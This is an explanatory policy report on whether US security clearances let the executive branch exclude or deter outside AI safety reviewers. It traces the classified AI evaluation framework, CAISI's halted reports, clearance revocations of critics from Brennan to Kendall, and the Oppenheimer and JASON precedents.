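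Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework and its legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first produced 132 pages, which disclosed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found in response. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

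One of those records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government gave three grounds for withholding it: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect internal deliberations and legal advice. It said disclosure of the records as a whole could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality for the emails about trusted partners. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

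Commercial confidentiality is a plausible reason to withhold customer lists. The national security ground is harder to assess for the framework, because the exemption covers only properly classified information, and the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In August the White House official defended the decision not to publish by saying that officials need not broadcast things just because they are unclassified, which suggests that at least part of the framework was unclassified then. Some passages may be classified, which would make the official's remark consistent with the national security claim. The government could then perhaps release the rest, but it says that it cannot separate out anything releasable.

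Whether the framework is classified or only unpublished matters to a reviewer because it presumably governs who may handle a developer's model during the 30 days. If the whole document is classified, an outside expert would need a clearance to read the rules she might work under. If it is only unpublished, officials could show it to her now, as they showed it to the companies.

### CAISI's testing and the halt to its reports

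Before the order, CAISI was the main federal tester of commercial models, and much of its work seems to have depended more on company consent than on clearances. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see abilities they might not see in the public product.

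CAISI said it had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, but CAISI did not say how many of the evaluations took place there, so the total gives little indication of how much of the testing requires a clearance.

Other agencies can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 to test models for dangers such as nuclear, biological and cyber weapons. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among the taskforce's first members. By May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies. The taskforce gives CAISI access to specialists whom a small civilian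 office could not employ itself, but it does not add independent reviewers, because its members represent government bodies.

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government implemented the order. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays the same report. Both articles rely on the Journal's unnamed sources, so neither independently confirms its report.

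Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to the National Cyber Director and the head of the White House science office (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). He supported the order's security aims and the NSA's part in them, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. One such report, from NIST, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025 but still behind the leading American ones. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

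The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared four weeks later, so the halt was not complete. The halt may not have applied to Chinese models, or officials may have made an exception for work with the British. The assessment did not mark a general return to publishing. Khanna complained in August that CAISI was no longer publishing results, and former officials said much the same in November. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of CAISI when Fall resigned in July.

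The halt makes the first premise somewhat more accurate, because researchers outside government now have less information. But a clearance would not give them the missing reports, because CAISI's unpublished results are not necessarily classified and officials would still have to decide to share them.

Clearances would matter more if the government moved CAISI's work to the NSA or the weapons laboratories, which Horizon in June thought possible, because outside experts would then have to work mostly in classified settings. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum that accompanied the order, already provides for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside AI experts whom agencies can call on. The reserve could bring badly needed skills into classified testing, but it would also increase the number of experts whose clearances the government could revoke.

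### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). As Security Executive Agent, Clayton also issues the standards every agency uses to grant and revoke clearances.

The overlap gives Clayton only limited power over reviewers. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA determines which models are covered. If the NSA sponsored an outside expert for classified tests, Clayton could change the general clearance rules but would not normally decide whether the expert got or kept a clearance.

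If the task force instead recruited experts through Clayton's own office, that office would be responsible for their clearances, and Clayton could personally decide any appeal. An expert who thought the task force had underestimated a model would be criticising the official who makes the final decision on her access. Any agency head who runs an AI programme has the same conflict of interest, but Clayton would also write the rules.

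### Which reviews a revocation could stop

As of December 2026, the executive could use clearances to remove a named expert from some kinds of review and not from others:

| Review work | Whose permission the reviewer needs | Would losing her clearance stop her? |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's benchmark and decisions on covered models | The government's | Yes |
| CAISI or TRAINS tests in a classified environment | The government's, and the developer's for unreleased models | Yes |
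| CAISI tests that use no classified material | The government's, and the developer's for unreleased models | Not by itself, though the government could drop her anyway |
| Private evaluation under contract | The developer's | No |
| Tests of a public product | None beyond the developer's terms of use | No |
| Tests of an open-weight model | None, once she has the weights | No |

Many experts do more than one of these jobs. An evaluator might spend part of the year advising the NSA and the rest working for developers under contract. If the NSA revoked her clearance, she could legally continue the private work, but a developer that wanted government business might hesitate to hire her. The table shows only what a revocation would stop outright, so it leaves out deterrence and indirect effects like this one.

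Outside reviewers therefore don't need a clearance for most of the evidence they now use. They do need one for questions that only classified knowledge can settle, such as whether a model's weapon design would work or whether the model could break into a particular military network. These are some of the gravest questions about a model, so the share of reviews that require a clearance understates how much clearances matter.

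Checking the government's own judgement also requires access to classified information. Suppose a university team shows that a public model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and the NSA has not designated the model as covered. The team can publish its result and warn people about the model. But without the classified benchmark, it cannot tell whether the NSA missed the danger, set the threshold too high or had a good reason to disagree. The executive branch decides who can see the benchmark.

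## Revocations of critics' clearances from 2018 to 2026

The argument that clearances give the executive branch a veto over reviewers also requires officials to be willing to use that power against people whose views they dislike. They have often used it against other critics. Since August 2018 President Trump and his officials have announced that about 100 named people would lose their clearances or their access to classified information. In 2025 Trump also told agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at several law firms. These are the main cases:

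| Date | Instrument | People | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2018 | Presidential statement | John Brennan, former CIA director | Erratic conduct, lying, "outbursts" about the administration |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive order | More than four dozen signers of a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop, and John Bolton | Election interference; for Bolton, a memoir |
| March and April 2025 | Executive orders | Lawyers at five firms | The firms' clients, cases and former colleagues |
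| 22 March 2025 | Presidential memorandum | 15 named people and the Biden family | Access "no longer in the national interest" |
| 9 April 2025 | Two presidential memoranda | Chris Krebs, Miles Taylor, and people at organisations linked to them | For Krebs, denying that the 2020 election was rigged and censoring speech; for Taylor, leaking |
| 19 August 2025 | Intelligence director's memo, posted online | 37 current and former officials | Politicising intelligence, leaking, poor analysis |
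| 7 August 2026 | Pentagon spokesman's post online | Frank Kendall, former Air Force secretary | Disclosing classified information |

In most of these cases the announcement came before, and apparently instead of, the ordinary procedure of written reasons and a chance to reply.

### John Brennan's unfinished revocation

Brennan ran the CIA under President Obama and often criticised Trump after leaving the agency. On 15 August 2018 the White House press secretary read a statement announcing Trump's decision to revoke Brennan's clearance. In *Statement on the Revocation of the Security Clearance*, Trump (2018) accused Brennan of misleading Congress, for example about CIA officers improperly accessing congressional staff's computer files. He also objected to Brennan's "wild outbursts on the internet and television" about the administration. The government's adjudicative guidelines allow dishonesty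 to count against anyone, but they have no heading for criticism of an administration. Trump added that he was considering action against nine other former officials.

Trump left it to National Security Council staff to arrange the revocation of John Brennan's clearance with the agencies, and they seem never to have finished. Later that month, Brennan said that nobody had notified him, and the Washington Post learned that the paperwork had been delayed, according to The Week's *Maybe Trump hasn't actually revoked John Brennan's security clearance after all*. In May 2019, the New York Times cited a source who said the White House had never followed through, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump never revoked John Brennan’s security clearance*. Brennan had meanwhile visited Congress to brief Democrats on national security.

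Brennan still lost access to classified information. In December 2018 he asked the CIA for his calendars, handwritten notes and the contents pages of his daily files so that he could write a memoir. Brennan (2020) describes the agency's response in a letter to its director, Gina Haspel. Five earlier directors and acting directors had received such material within weeks. The CIA's general counsel acknowledged that the regulations allowed such access whether or not he held a clearance, but for most of a year she told his lawyer that officials outside the agency were considering the request. In November 2019 she said that Trump had issued a written directive in August 2018 forbidding anyone in the intelligence agencies to share classified information with Brennan. The White House confirmed in July 2020 that it was enforcing the directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Brennan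 blocked from accessing classified information*.

Brennan may have remained formally eligible while the president cut off his access. If the president issued a similar directive about a reviewer, she might not learn of it until an agency denied a request a year later.

### The orders of January and March 2025

On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered that clearances be revoked for former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter in October 2020. The letter concerned emails from a laptop that Joe Biden's son Hunter had left at a repair shop. AP's *A look at those Trump has targeted* reports that the signers saw "the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation" but wrote that they did not know whether the emails were authentic. John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, said no intelligence supported their suspicion. In the 2025 order, Trump accused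 them of using the intelligence agencies' standing to manipulate an election.

The government had a real grievance about the letter. Federal prosecutors later used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial on gun charges, and Michael Morell, the former acting CIA director who organised the letter, told Congress that he had partly wanted to help Joe Biden win. But Trump revoked the signers' clearances without distinguishing among them, more than four years later, for an opinion they had hedged. AI researchers also sign open letters, and some of their warnings will turn out to be wrong. If a later president can revoke their clearances over a hedged warning that proves mistaken, they take a risk each time they sign one.

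In the memorandum of 22 March 2025, Trump gave almost no reason for ending 15 people's access to classified information, saying only that it was no longer in the national interest. Law&Crime, a legal news site, contrasts this with the heated language of the law firm orders. The 15 included Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, former Secretary of State Antony Blinken, and two prosecutors who had brought cases against Trump. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had announced some of the revocations on social media earlier that month, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) in a case brought by one of the 15, the lawyer Mark Zaid.

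The effect varied widely. A state prosecutor such as Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, rarely needs classified information, so the loss was probably symbolic for him. Zaid represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, and he could not take part fully in their cases without access, which he regained in January 2026. If anyone on the list held a clearance through a private employer, the memorandum also directed agencies to tell that employer about the revocation.

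#### Biden's decision in 2021

Trump's defenders can point out that Biden acted first. In February 2021 Biden said Trump should no longer receive the intelligence briefings customarily given to former presidents, citing his "erratic behavior" and the risk that he would accidentally disclose information. In February 2025 Trump ended Biden's briefings in return.

Biden's 2021 decision to end Trump's briefings was not a revocation, because a former president receives briefings as a courtesy from his successor and doesn't go through the vetting that other people need for a clearance. Biden decided in effect that Trump had no need to know. He made no finding of ineligibility that would follow Trump to another job, and he left the clearances of Trump's associates alone. Trump's decision to end Biden's briefings was the same kind of act. Biden's decision shows that a Democratic president was also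 willing to cut off a political opponent's access, but it is weak evidence of how he would have treated a critical expert.

### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

Krebs's case most closely resembles that of an AI reviewer, because Trump penalised him for a technical judgement. Krebs led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their voting systems. In November 2020 the agency published a statement by election officials calling that month's election the most secure in American history, and Krebs publicly rebutted claims that machines had switched votes. Trump dismissed him within days. Recounts, audits and dozens of lawsuits turned up no fraud that could have changed the result.

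On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs still held. He accused Krebs of falsely denying that the election was rigged, and of suppressing conservative views through CISA's work on misinformation. In the same memorandum he told the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to review Krebs's conduct in office, so he ordered the revocation before that review had begun.

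By then Krebs was a senior executive at SentinelOne, a company that uses AI to detect cyberattacks. Trump also told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, naming SentinelOne, pending a review of whether those clearances served the national interest. Nobody accused these employees of anything. SentinelOne said fewer than ten employees held clearances, it would cooperate, and it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum, saying he wanted to fight it from outside the company.

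No public evidence shows that SentinelOne pushed him out, and he presented the decision as his own. Still, the order made his presence there a problem for his colleagues, even though it affected fewer than ten of the large company's employees. Reuters asked more than 30 large cybersecurity companies and industry bodies for comment, and only one, an industry group, responded with any. Later in April, dozens of security experts, many of them academics, signed an open letter defending him, organised by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Most of the academics probably didn't have government contracts and cleared staff to protect, as the companies did.

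A private AI testing group would be exposed in the same way as SentinelOne. Suppose six of its 40 employees hold clearances for work with the NSA, and one of the other 34 publishes an article that angers the White House. If agencies suspended all six clearances pending a review, the group would lose its classified work for months, although none of the six wrote the article. Its managers would then have a reason to ask the author to leave, or to insist on reading the next article before publication.

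In a second memorandum on 9 April, Trump revoked the clearance of Miles Taylor, a former homeland security official who had written anonymously about resistance to Trump inside the first administration. Trump accused him of leaking. In *I criticized Trump and lost my clearance*, Taylor (2026) attributes the decision to his criticism alone. In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to suspend clearances at organisations associated with Taylor, including the University of Pennsylvania.

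### The law firms that made deals

Trump had already used collective suspension on a larger scale against law firms. Between 6 March and 9 April 2025 he issued orders against Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Each order required agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at the firm pending a review, limit its lawyers' entry to federal buildings, and stop hiring from the firm. Agencies also had to make government contractors disclose any business with the firm, which put pressure on its clients too.

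Trump's reasons mostly concerned particular clients or colleagues, so a lawyer could lose her clearance because of someone she had never worked with. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Jenner & Block had rehired Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor in the investigation of Trump's ties to Russia, and WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who led that investigation.

Four of the five firms sued and won, and the fifth, Paul Weiss, made a deal. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that it and the administration both supported, and Trump withdrew his week-old order against the firm. Eight more firms then made deals without having received an order. They promised $100 million or $125 million of free work each, which brought the total to $940 million.

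These deals are the clearest evidence that such orders can change the behaviour of people they don't name. Most of the firms that Trump named fought back, while several he hadn't named made deals. But the deals are weak evidence about clearances in particular, because the clearance suspensions were probably a small part of what the firms feared. A large commercial firm may have only a few cleared lawyers, and it had much more to lose from clients leaving. Several of the firms also faced federal inquiries into their diversity programmes.

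### The 37 officials named in August 2025

On 19 August 2025 Gabbard posted a memo online that revoked the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials. She said Trump had directed it. Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* reports that neither the memo nor her accompanying post gave evidence. Some of the 37 had worked on the intelligence agencies' assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election. Others had signed a letter supporting an impeachment inquiry into Trump. The activist Laura Loomer had drawn attention to that letter a month before the memo, noting that some signers still held clearances.

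Nightingale reports in *Tulsi Gabbard terminates 37 security clearances for individuals relating to Russia hoax* that the memo also ended any government job or contract the 37 held. The memo may have had little effect on former officials with no cleared work, and AP could not establish how many of the 37 still had a clearance. But Barnes and Haberman of the New York Times report that at least three senior officials lost their jobs. They included Shelby Pierson, who had warned Congress about Russian meddling in the 2020 election, and a CIA analyst serving under cover.

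Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee wrote to Gabbard on 8 September to ask what evidence she had against each person, whether she had consulted the agencies that employed them, and whether she had checked for undercover officers before publishing the names (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2025). They also objected that at least two of the 37 worked for Congress. If Congress set up its own team to check the executive's AI testing, as some reformers want, the executive could revoke the team's clearances in the same way.

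#### Vinh Nguyen

The third senior official was Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist. The agency recruited him at 17, and he became its first chief responsible AI officer. In that job he had to speed up the agency's use of AI while keeping that use lawful and protective of privacy, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vinh X. Nguyen*. The House Democrats wrote that he was leading the NSA's work on AI when he lost his clearance.

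The accusation against Nguyen went back to 2016, when he was the intelligence agencies' senior cyber analyst. An anonymous analyst said that his boss had ordered him to stop investigating some cyber activity attributed to Russia and to leave his findings out of the assessment. Gabbard's office, ODNI, published the analyst's account in *Russia Hoax Whistleblower Threatened, Multiple Attempts to Report Wrongdoing Were Ignored*. In a separate timeline, ODNI alleged that the officer in Nguyen's post had pressed the analyst to accept findings about Russia. Officials had blacked out the boss's name in the analyst's statement, but RealClearInvestigations' *Whistleblower Ties Clinton Campaign to Fake Russia Hack* (2025) used federal records to identify him as Nguyen. Sebastian Gorka, a Trump national security official, promoted the article on social media. Gabbard's memo came 11 days after the article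 appeared.

The NSA's acting director, Lieutenant General William Hartman, heard that Nguyen was on the list and tried to stop the revocation. He asked Gabbard for the evidence and she refused, according to Newsmax's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025), which cites the New York Times. The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Ignored Plea From Acting NSA Director to Not ‘Purge’ Top Mind* adds that the Times found no evidence that Nguyen had mishandled classified data, made poor analytic judgements or politicised his work. *Quantum Leaps* (2025), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, calls the analyst's claims flimsy.

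Even if the analyst's account is accurate, it describes a supervisor overruling a subordinate about a draft nearly nine years before the revocation. Doing that to suppress inconvenient findings would be a serious failing in an intelligence officer, but it isn't obviously a security risk. An agency would normally have had to connect the conduct to one of the adjudicative guidelines and let Nguyen respond. Gabbard's refusal to show Hartman the evidence is hard to defend, because he ran the agency that would lose Nguyen and could read classified material.

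Nguyen still works in AI. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organisation, and co-chairs an industry group on privacy in frontier AI, according to the Council's *Vinh Nguyen*. He also advises Anthropic, so he can work on its models but could not review them independently. Ten months after Nguyen lost his clearance, Trump gave the NSA a central role in classified testing of AI models, which the agency had to take on without Nguyen, who had led its AI work.

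#### Harry Hannah

Harry Hannah, who retired from the CIA in 2018 and then worked for a contractor, learned he was on the list when a friend emailed to offer sympathy. In The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet*, which appeared a year later, he writes that nobody in government had contacted him before the announcement or since, but officials told his employer to end his access, and he lost his job. He says he was not a Russia analyst, had no part in the 2016 assessment, did not use social media and still does not know why he was listed.

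This is one man's account, and The Steady State is a group of former officials who oppose the administration's treatment of the civil service. But the details, including the memo's lack of evidence, fit the other reporting. Hannah's friend emailed to ask what Hannah had done and remarked that his writings had not been very anti-Trump. The friend assumed at once that officials were punishing criticism.

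A list that seems arbitrary could deter people more than a predictable one, because they can't tell which opinions are safe. It could also deter them less, because an expert who thinks silence won't protect her has less reason to keep quiet.

### Frank Kendall

On 7 August 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced online that Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden, could no longer have access to classified information or hold any sensitive position. Parnell said Kendall had disclosed classified information about Air Force One's capabilities to a media outlet, which Parnell did not name.

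The New York Times had reported in July on security concerns about a jet that Qatar had given Trump for use as Air Force One. ABC News' *Pentagon revokes former Air Force secretary's access to classified information* (2026) reports that the Times quoted Kendall as saying that the upgrades were done too quickly to include all the usual modifications, and that he was surprised the plane had flown abroad. Neither remark describes a specific capability. Kendall may have said more in private, and the Pentagon may have evidence that he did. AP's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) reports that he denies disclosing anything classified.

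Kendall hired Zaid, who said the Pentagon had not told Kendall which information he had allegedly revealed. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that the online post was the only communication the two had received by mid-August. The Pentagon had not sent the usual statement of reasons. Zaid planned to include Kendall's claim in a joint lawsuit with others who had lost clearances since January 2025. Searches on 6 December 2026 found no report that they had filed it.

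### The government's case

Trump set out the best argument for these decisions in his 2018 statement on Brennan. Former officials keep their access so that their successors can consult them, and as a professional courtesy. If nobody in government wants an official's advice, the first reason no longer applies, and the government does not owe a courtesy to someone who attacks it. Trump also argued that partisan former officials use real or apparent access to make their criticism sound better informed than it is. These arguments reasonably support letting unused clearances lapse, and a rule that did so for every former official after a fixed time would be hard to criticise, but they do not justify singling out critics.

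In ODNI's *First 100 Days* (2025), Gabbard's office made the stronger claim that the people it had removed by the spring of 2025 had "abused public trust for political purposes" and that the revocations would keep intelligence objective. The same release says that clearances were also revoked for intelligence staff who took part in sexually explicit chat groups on an NSA system. These staff had apparently not criticised Trump, so not every revocation Gabbard announced was retaliation.

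Allegations of leaking deserve more weight than complaints about bias, because the guidelines cover the handling of protected information and an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without repeating the leak. That can explain why the public hears nothing, but not why Hannah heard nothing or why Zaid was still waiting for details in Kendall's case. Executive Order 12968 calls for a written explanation to each person. Gabbard instead accused 37 people in one memo of some or all of four kinds of misconduct without saying who had done what, so although some of them may well have broken the rules, nobody outside her office can tell which.

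### Evidence that revocations deter others

The public evidence for a deterrent effect is mainly testimony and episodes such as the law firm deals, rather than surveys or other measurements. *The Censorship Machine* (Curlee, 2026) argues that public retaliation has taught current and former national security officials to stay silent. William Burns, who ran the CIA under Biden, wrote that the aim was to make public servants apprehensive about what they say. Both are well-placed observers, but both oppose the policy.

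Several people continued to speak out after losing their clearances. On the day of Trump's announcement, Brennan said he would "not relent", public radio station KOSU reported. William McRaven, the retired admiral who had overseen the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, publicly asked Trump to revoke his clearance as well. Kendall announced his lawsuit on television three days after the Pentagon's post.

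These cases can't settle the question, because the people who speak out are the ones the threat did not stop. They also tend to have reputations, pensions or book contracts that make a clearance less important to them. People who were deterred leave no public trace, since a mid-career analyst who turns down an interview to keep a contract is unlikely to announce why.

It would also be hard to separate the effect of clearance revocations from that of other events in 2025. Curlee reports that the administration pushed thousands of national security professionals out of their jobs, including at least 20 Justice Department prosecutors and staff who had worked for Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump. In the same week as the memo on the 37, Gabbard said she would cut her office's staff by more than 40%, according to Connecticut Public's *Former CIA officer and Army veteran discusses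 having security clearance revoked* (2025). An official who went quiet that August might have feared losing her job whether or not it required a clearance.

A better test would compare former officials whose clearances were active in August 2025 with similar colleagues whose clearances had already lapsed. If the first group gave fewer interviews and signed fewer open letters afterwards than the second, fear of losing a clearance would be a likely cause. The government does not publish the names of clearance holders, so a researcher would probably need an anonymous survey.

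### No known case involving an AI safety reviewer

A single news search on 6 December 2026 found no clearance revocations aimed at AI safety reviewers. It would not have found cases where an agency quietly stopped inviting an expert. But the administration has usually publicized its revocations, so a public one against a well-known reviewer would probably have turned up.

The cases of Nguyen and Krebs are the closest to that of an AI reviewer, but both stem from disputes about elections. Most of the people in these cases had investigated Trump, prosecuted him, written about him or contradicted him about an election. A report that a model helps people write malware does not involve him personally, which is the best reason to doubt that the pattern will extend to AI reviewers.

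Kendall's case weakens that reassurance somewhat, because he had questioned whether a piece of equipment was ready for use after the president had staked his own credibility on it. An AI reviewer could easily do the same. For example, an outside expert who has seen the results of a classified test might tell a reporter only that she would not yet trust a certain model in a military system. Officials could reply that she had disclosed classified information, and she could not show that her remark came from public sources without discussing the classified results.

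## Scientific advisers whose access the government cut or tried to control

An AI reviewer is more likely to annoy officials with a technical opinion about a programme they want than by opposing the president in a political dispute. In past clashes with scientific advisers, the government has used other methods besides revoking clearances. It revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance, but it put pressure on the advisory group JASON through funding and on a nuclear safety board through rules about what its staff could see.

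### J. Robert Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the panel whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. They doubted that the existing design would work, and they expected the programme to divert reactor capacity from ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected morally to a weapon with no upper limit on its power. President Truman went ahead in January 1950. The 1949 design proved unworkable, and Oppenheimer dropped his technical objections after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951.

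By late 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant to the commission, on a contract that ran until 30 June 1954. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets. In December the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, showed Oppenheimer a draft of the charges and gave him the chance to resign quietly. Oppenheimer asked for a hearing instead. Nearly all the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, and lies he had told wartime security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to develop it, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

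A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It unanimously found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented because the commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 knowing most of the same facts. The commission then ruled against Oppenheimer by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his contract ran out. Its majority relied on his dishonesty and his associations, and said it had attached no importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented.

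The commission could have stopped using Oppenheimer without revoking his clearance. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who had also opposed the crash programme, told the board, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Letting the contract expire would have ended Oppenheimer's work for the commission, but other agencies could still have asked for his advice. The revocation, after a widely reported hearing, made that very unlikely.

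Rabi had also signed the 1949 report, condemning the hydrogen bomb in even stronger moral terms than Oppenheimer, yet he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as the panel's chairman. Opposing the bomb was therefore not enough to make a scientist lose his access. Oppenheimer's opponents had grounds against him that they lacked against Rabi, and some were serious, including his admitted wartime lies. But those lies were a decade old and became disqualifying only after he had made enemies over nuclear policy. An AI researcher with an awkward but long-settled item in her file, such as a former business partner in China, would be vulnerable in the same way if officials came to dislike her findings.

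#### What the hearing protected

Oppenheimer received written charges, had lawyers, called dozens of witnesses and could cross-examine those who testified against him. Chris Krebs and Vinh Nguyen got much less than that in 2025. The commission also published the transcript, so outsiders could judge the evidence. Its publication did Strauss lasting harm, and resentment over the case contributed to the Senate's refusal in 1959 to confirm him as commerce secretary.

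The hearing gave Oppenheimer little protection. His lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when classified matters came up. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, had clearance and could surprise witnesses with documents the defence had never seen. The board members spent a week reading the FBI's file before the hearing. The FBI had also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed reports of his conversations with his lawyers to the commission.

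In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) cites a "flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" and evidence of bias that emerged later. The order corrected the record, but it came too late to help Oppenheimer, who had died 55 years earlier.

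Agencies can also avoid the hearing. In 2008 the Energy Department used a national security exception to revoke physicist Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni's clearance without a hearing.

Oppenheimer's best protection was his job outside the government as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its trustees, who included Strauss, kept him on. An AI reviewer at a university would have similar job security, but one at a small testing company might not. Without a clearance, either would still have more to work on than Oppenheimer did, since a physicist without one in 1954 could say almost nothing useful about hydrogen bomb design.

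### JASON

JASON is a group of academic scientists, many with clearances, who have studied technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies since about 1960. Their subjects have ranged from the state of the nuclear deterrent to ways of measuring carbon dioxide emissions for climate treaties, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). Some of their reports are classified. The government pays for the studies, but the members choose new members. Officials have twice cut off the group's main contract, and no public account of either dispute involves a clearance.

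#### The dispute over members in 2002

The first break came when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), JASON's main sponsor, asked to select three new members. JASON refused, and DARPA ended the contract. Rush Holt, a physicist in Congress, gave this account in a letter to a colleague, which the American Institute of Physics reproduced. He argued that choosing its own members kept the group's advice unbiased.

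DARPA gave a different reason. According to a news report circulated on the Information Security News mailing list, its spokeswoman said JASON had been very valuable in the Cold War, on problems such as detecting submarines, but had failed to adapt to the times. She would not comment on whether the agency had tried to force members on the group. Steven Block, a JASON member at Stanford, blamed political influence.

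DARPA had some reason to complain. A group that picks its own successors may well keep picking people like itself, and an agency that pays for advice can reasonably want expertise in newer fields. But DARPA could have named the fields it wanted and left JASON to find the people. Three nominees could have shaped particular studies, because small teams write them, even though they could not have outvoted the other 50 or so members. Once JASON had accepted three, it would also have found it harder to refuse the next three.

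JASON survived because another part of the Pentagon wanted its work. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) describes three months of uncertainty before a new deal was close. On 10 May 2002, JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). That office oversees DARPA, so DARPA's superiors had in effect overruled it. The contract ran only to the end of the year, but JASON's members had kept control of their membership.

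The group had also never depended on one customer. It received about $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies, according to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. The institute says the rift alienated many members, and that some feared it would deter other scientists from serving on advisory panels.

#### The cancelled contract of 2019

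Those other customers helped less in 2019, because they ordered their studies through a single Pentagon contract. The Pentagon had invited bids for a replacement contract but cancelled the competition on 28 March, two days before the old contract expired. An official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2019) said the Pentagon offered to pay for one study but not to renew the arrangement that let other agencies commission their own. The responsible office refused to discuss its reasons. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Mike Griffin, thought the group was no longer worth funding and preferred other sources of independent analysis.

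Within weeks the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons programme, announced plans to take over the contract, according to the public radio station WAMC. The House also added $3 million for JASON's overheads to the defence bill for fiscal 2021, and by December 2020 the Pentagon was planning to seek bids for the group's administrative support, the Federation of American Scientists reported. JASON's existing members continued to choose its new members.

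JASON was still active in 2024, when the National Science Foundation published the group's study of research security. There has been little public reporting on JASON's funding since 2020, so it is unclear how secure the group's position was in 2026.

JASON's history suggests that reviewers who fall out with one office may be able to find another sponsor. This offers much less protection against a president, because every sponsor that rescued the group belonged to the executive branch. A president could order all agencies to stop sharing classified information with a JASON member, as Trump did with former CIA director John Brennan in 2018, and a second sponsor could not restore her access.

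A gap of several months between contracts also did little damage to JASON, because its members were mostly tenured professors who met for a few weeks a year. An AI reviewer with a 30-day testing window could not wait that long.

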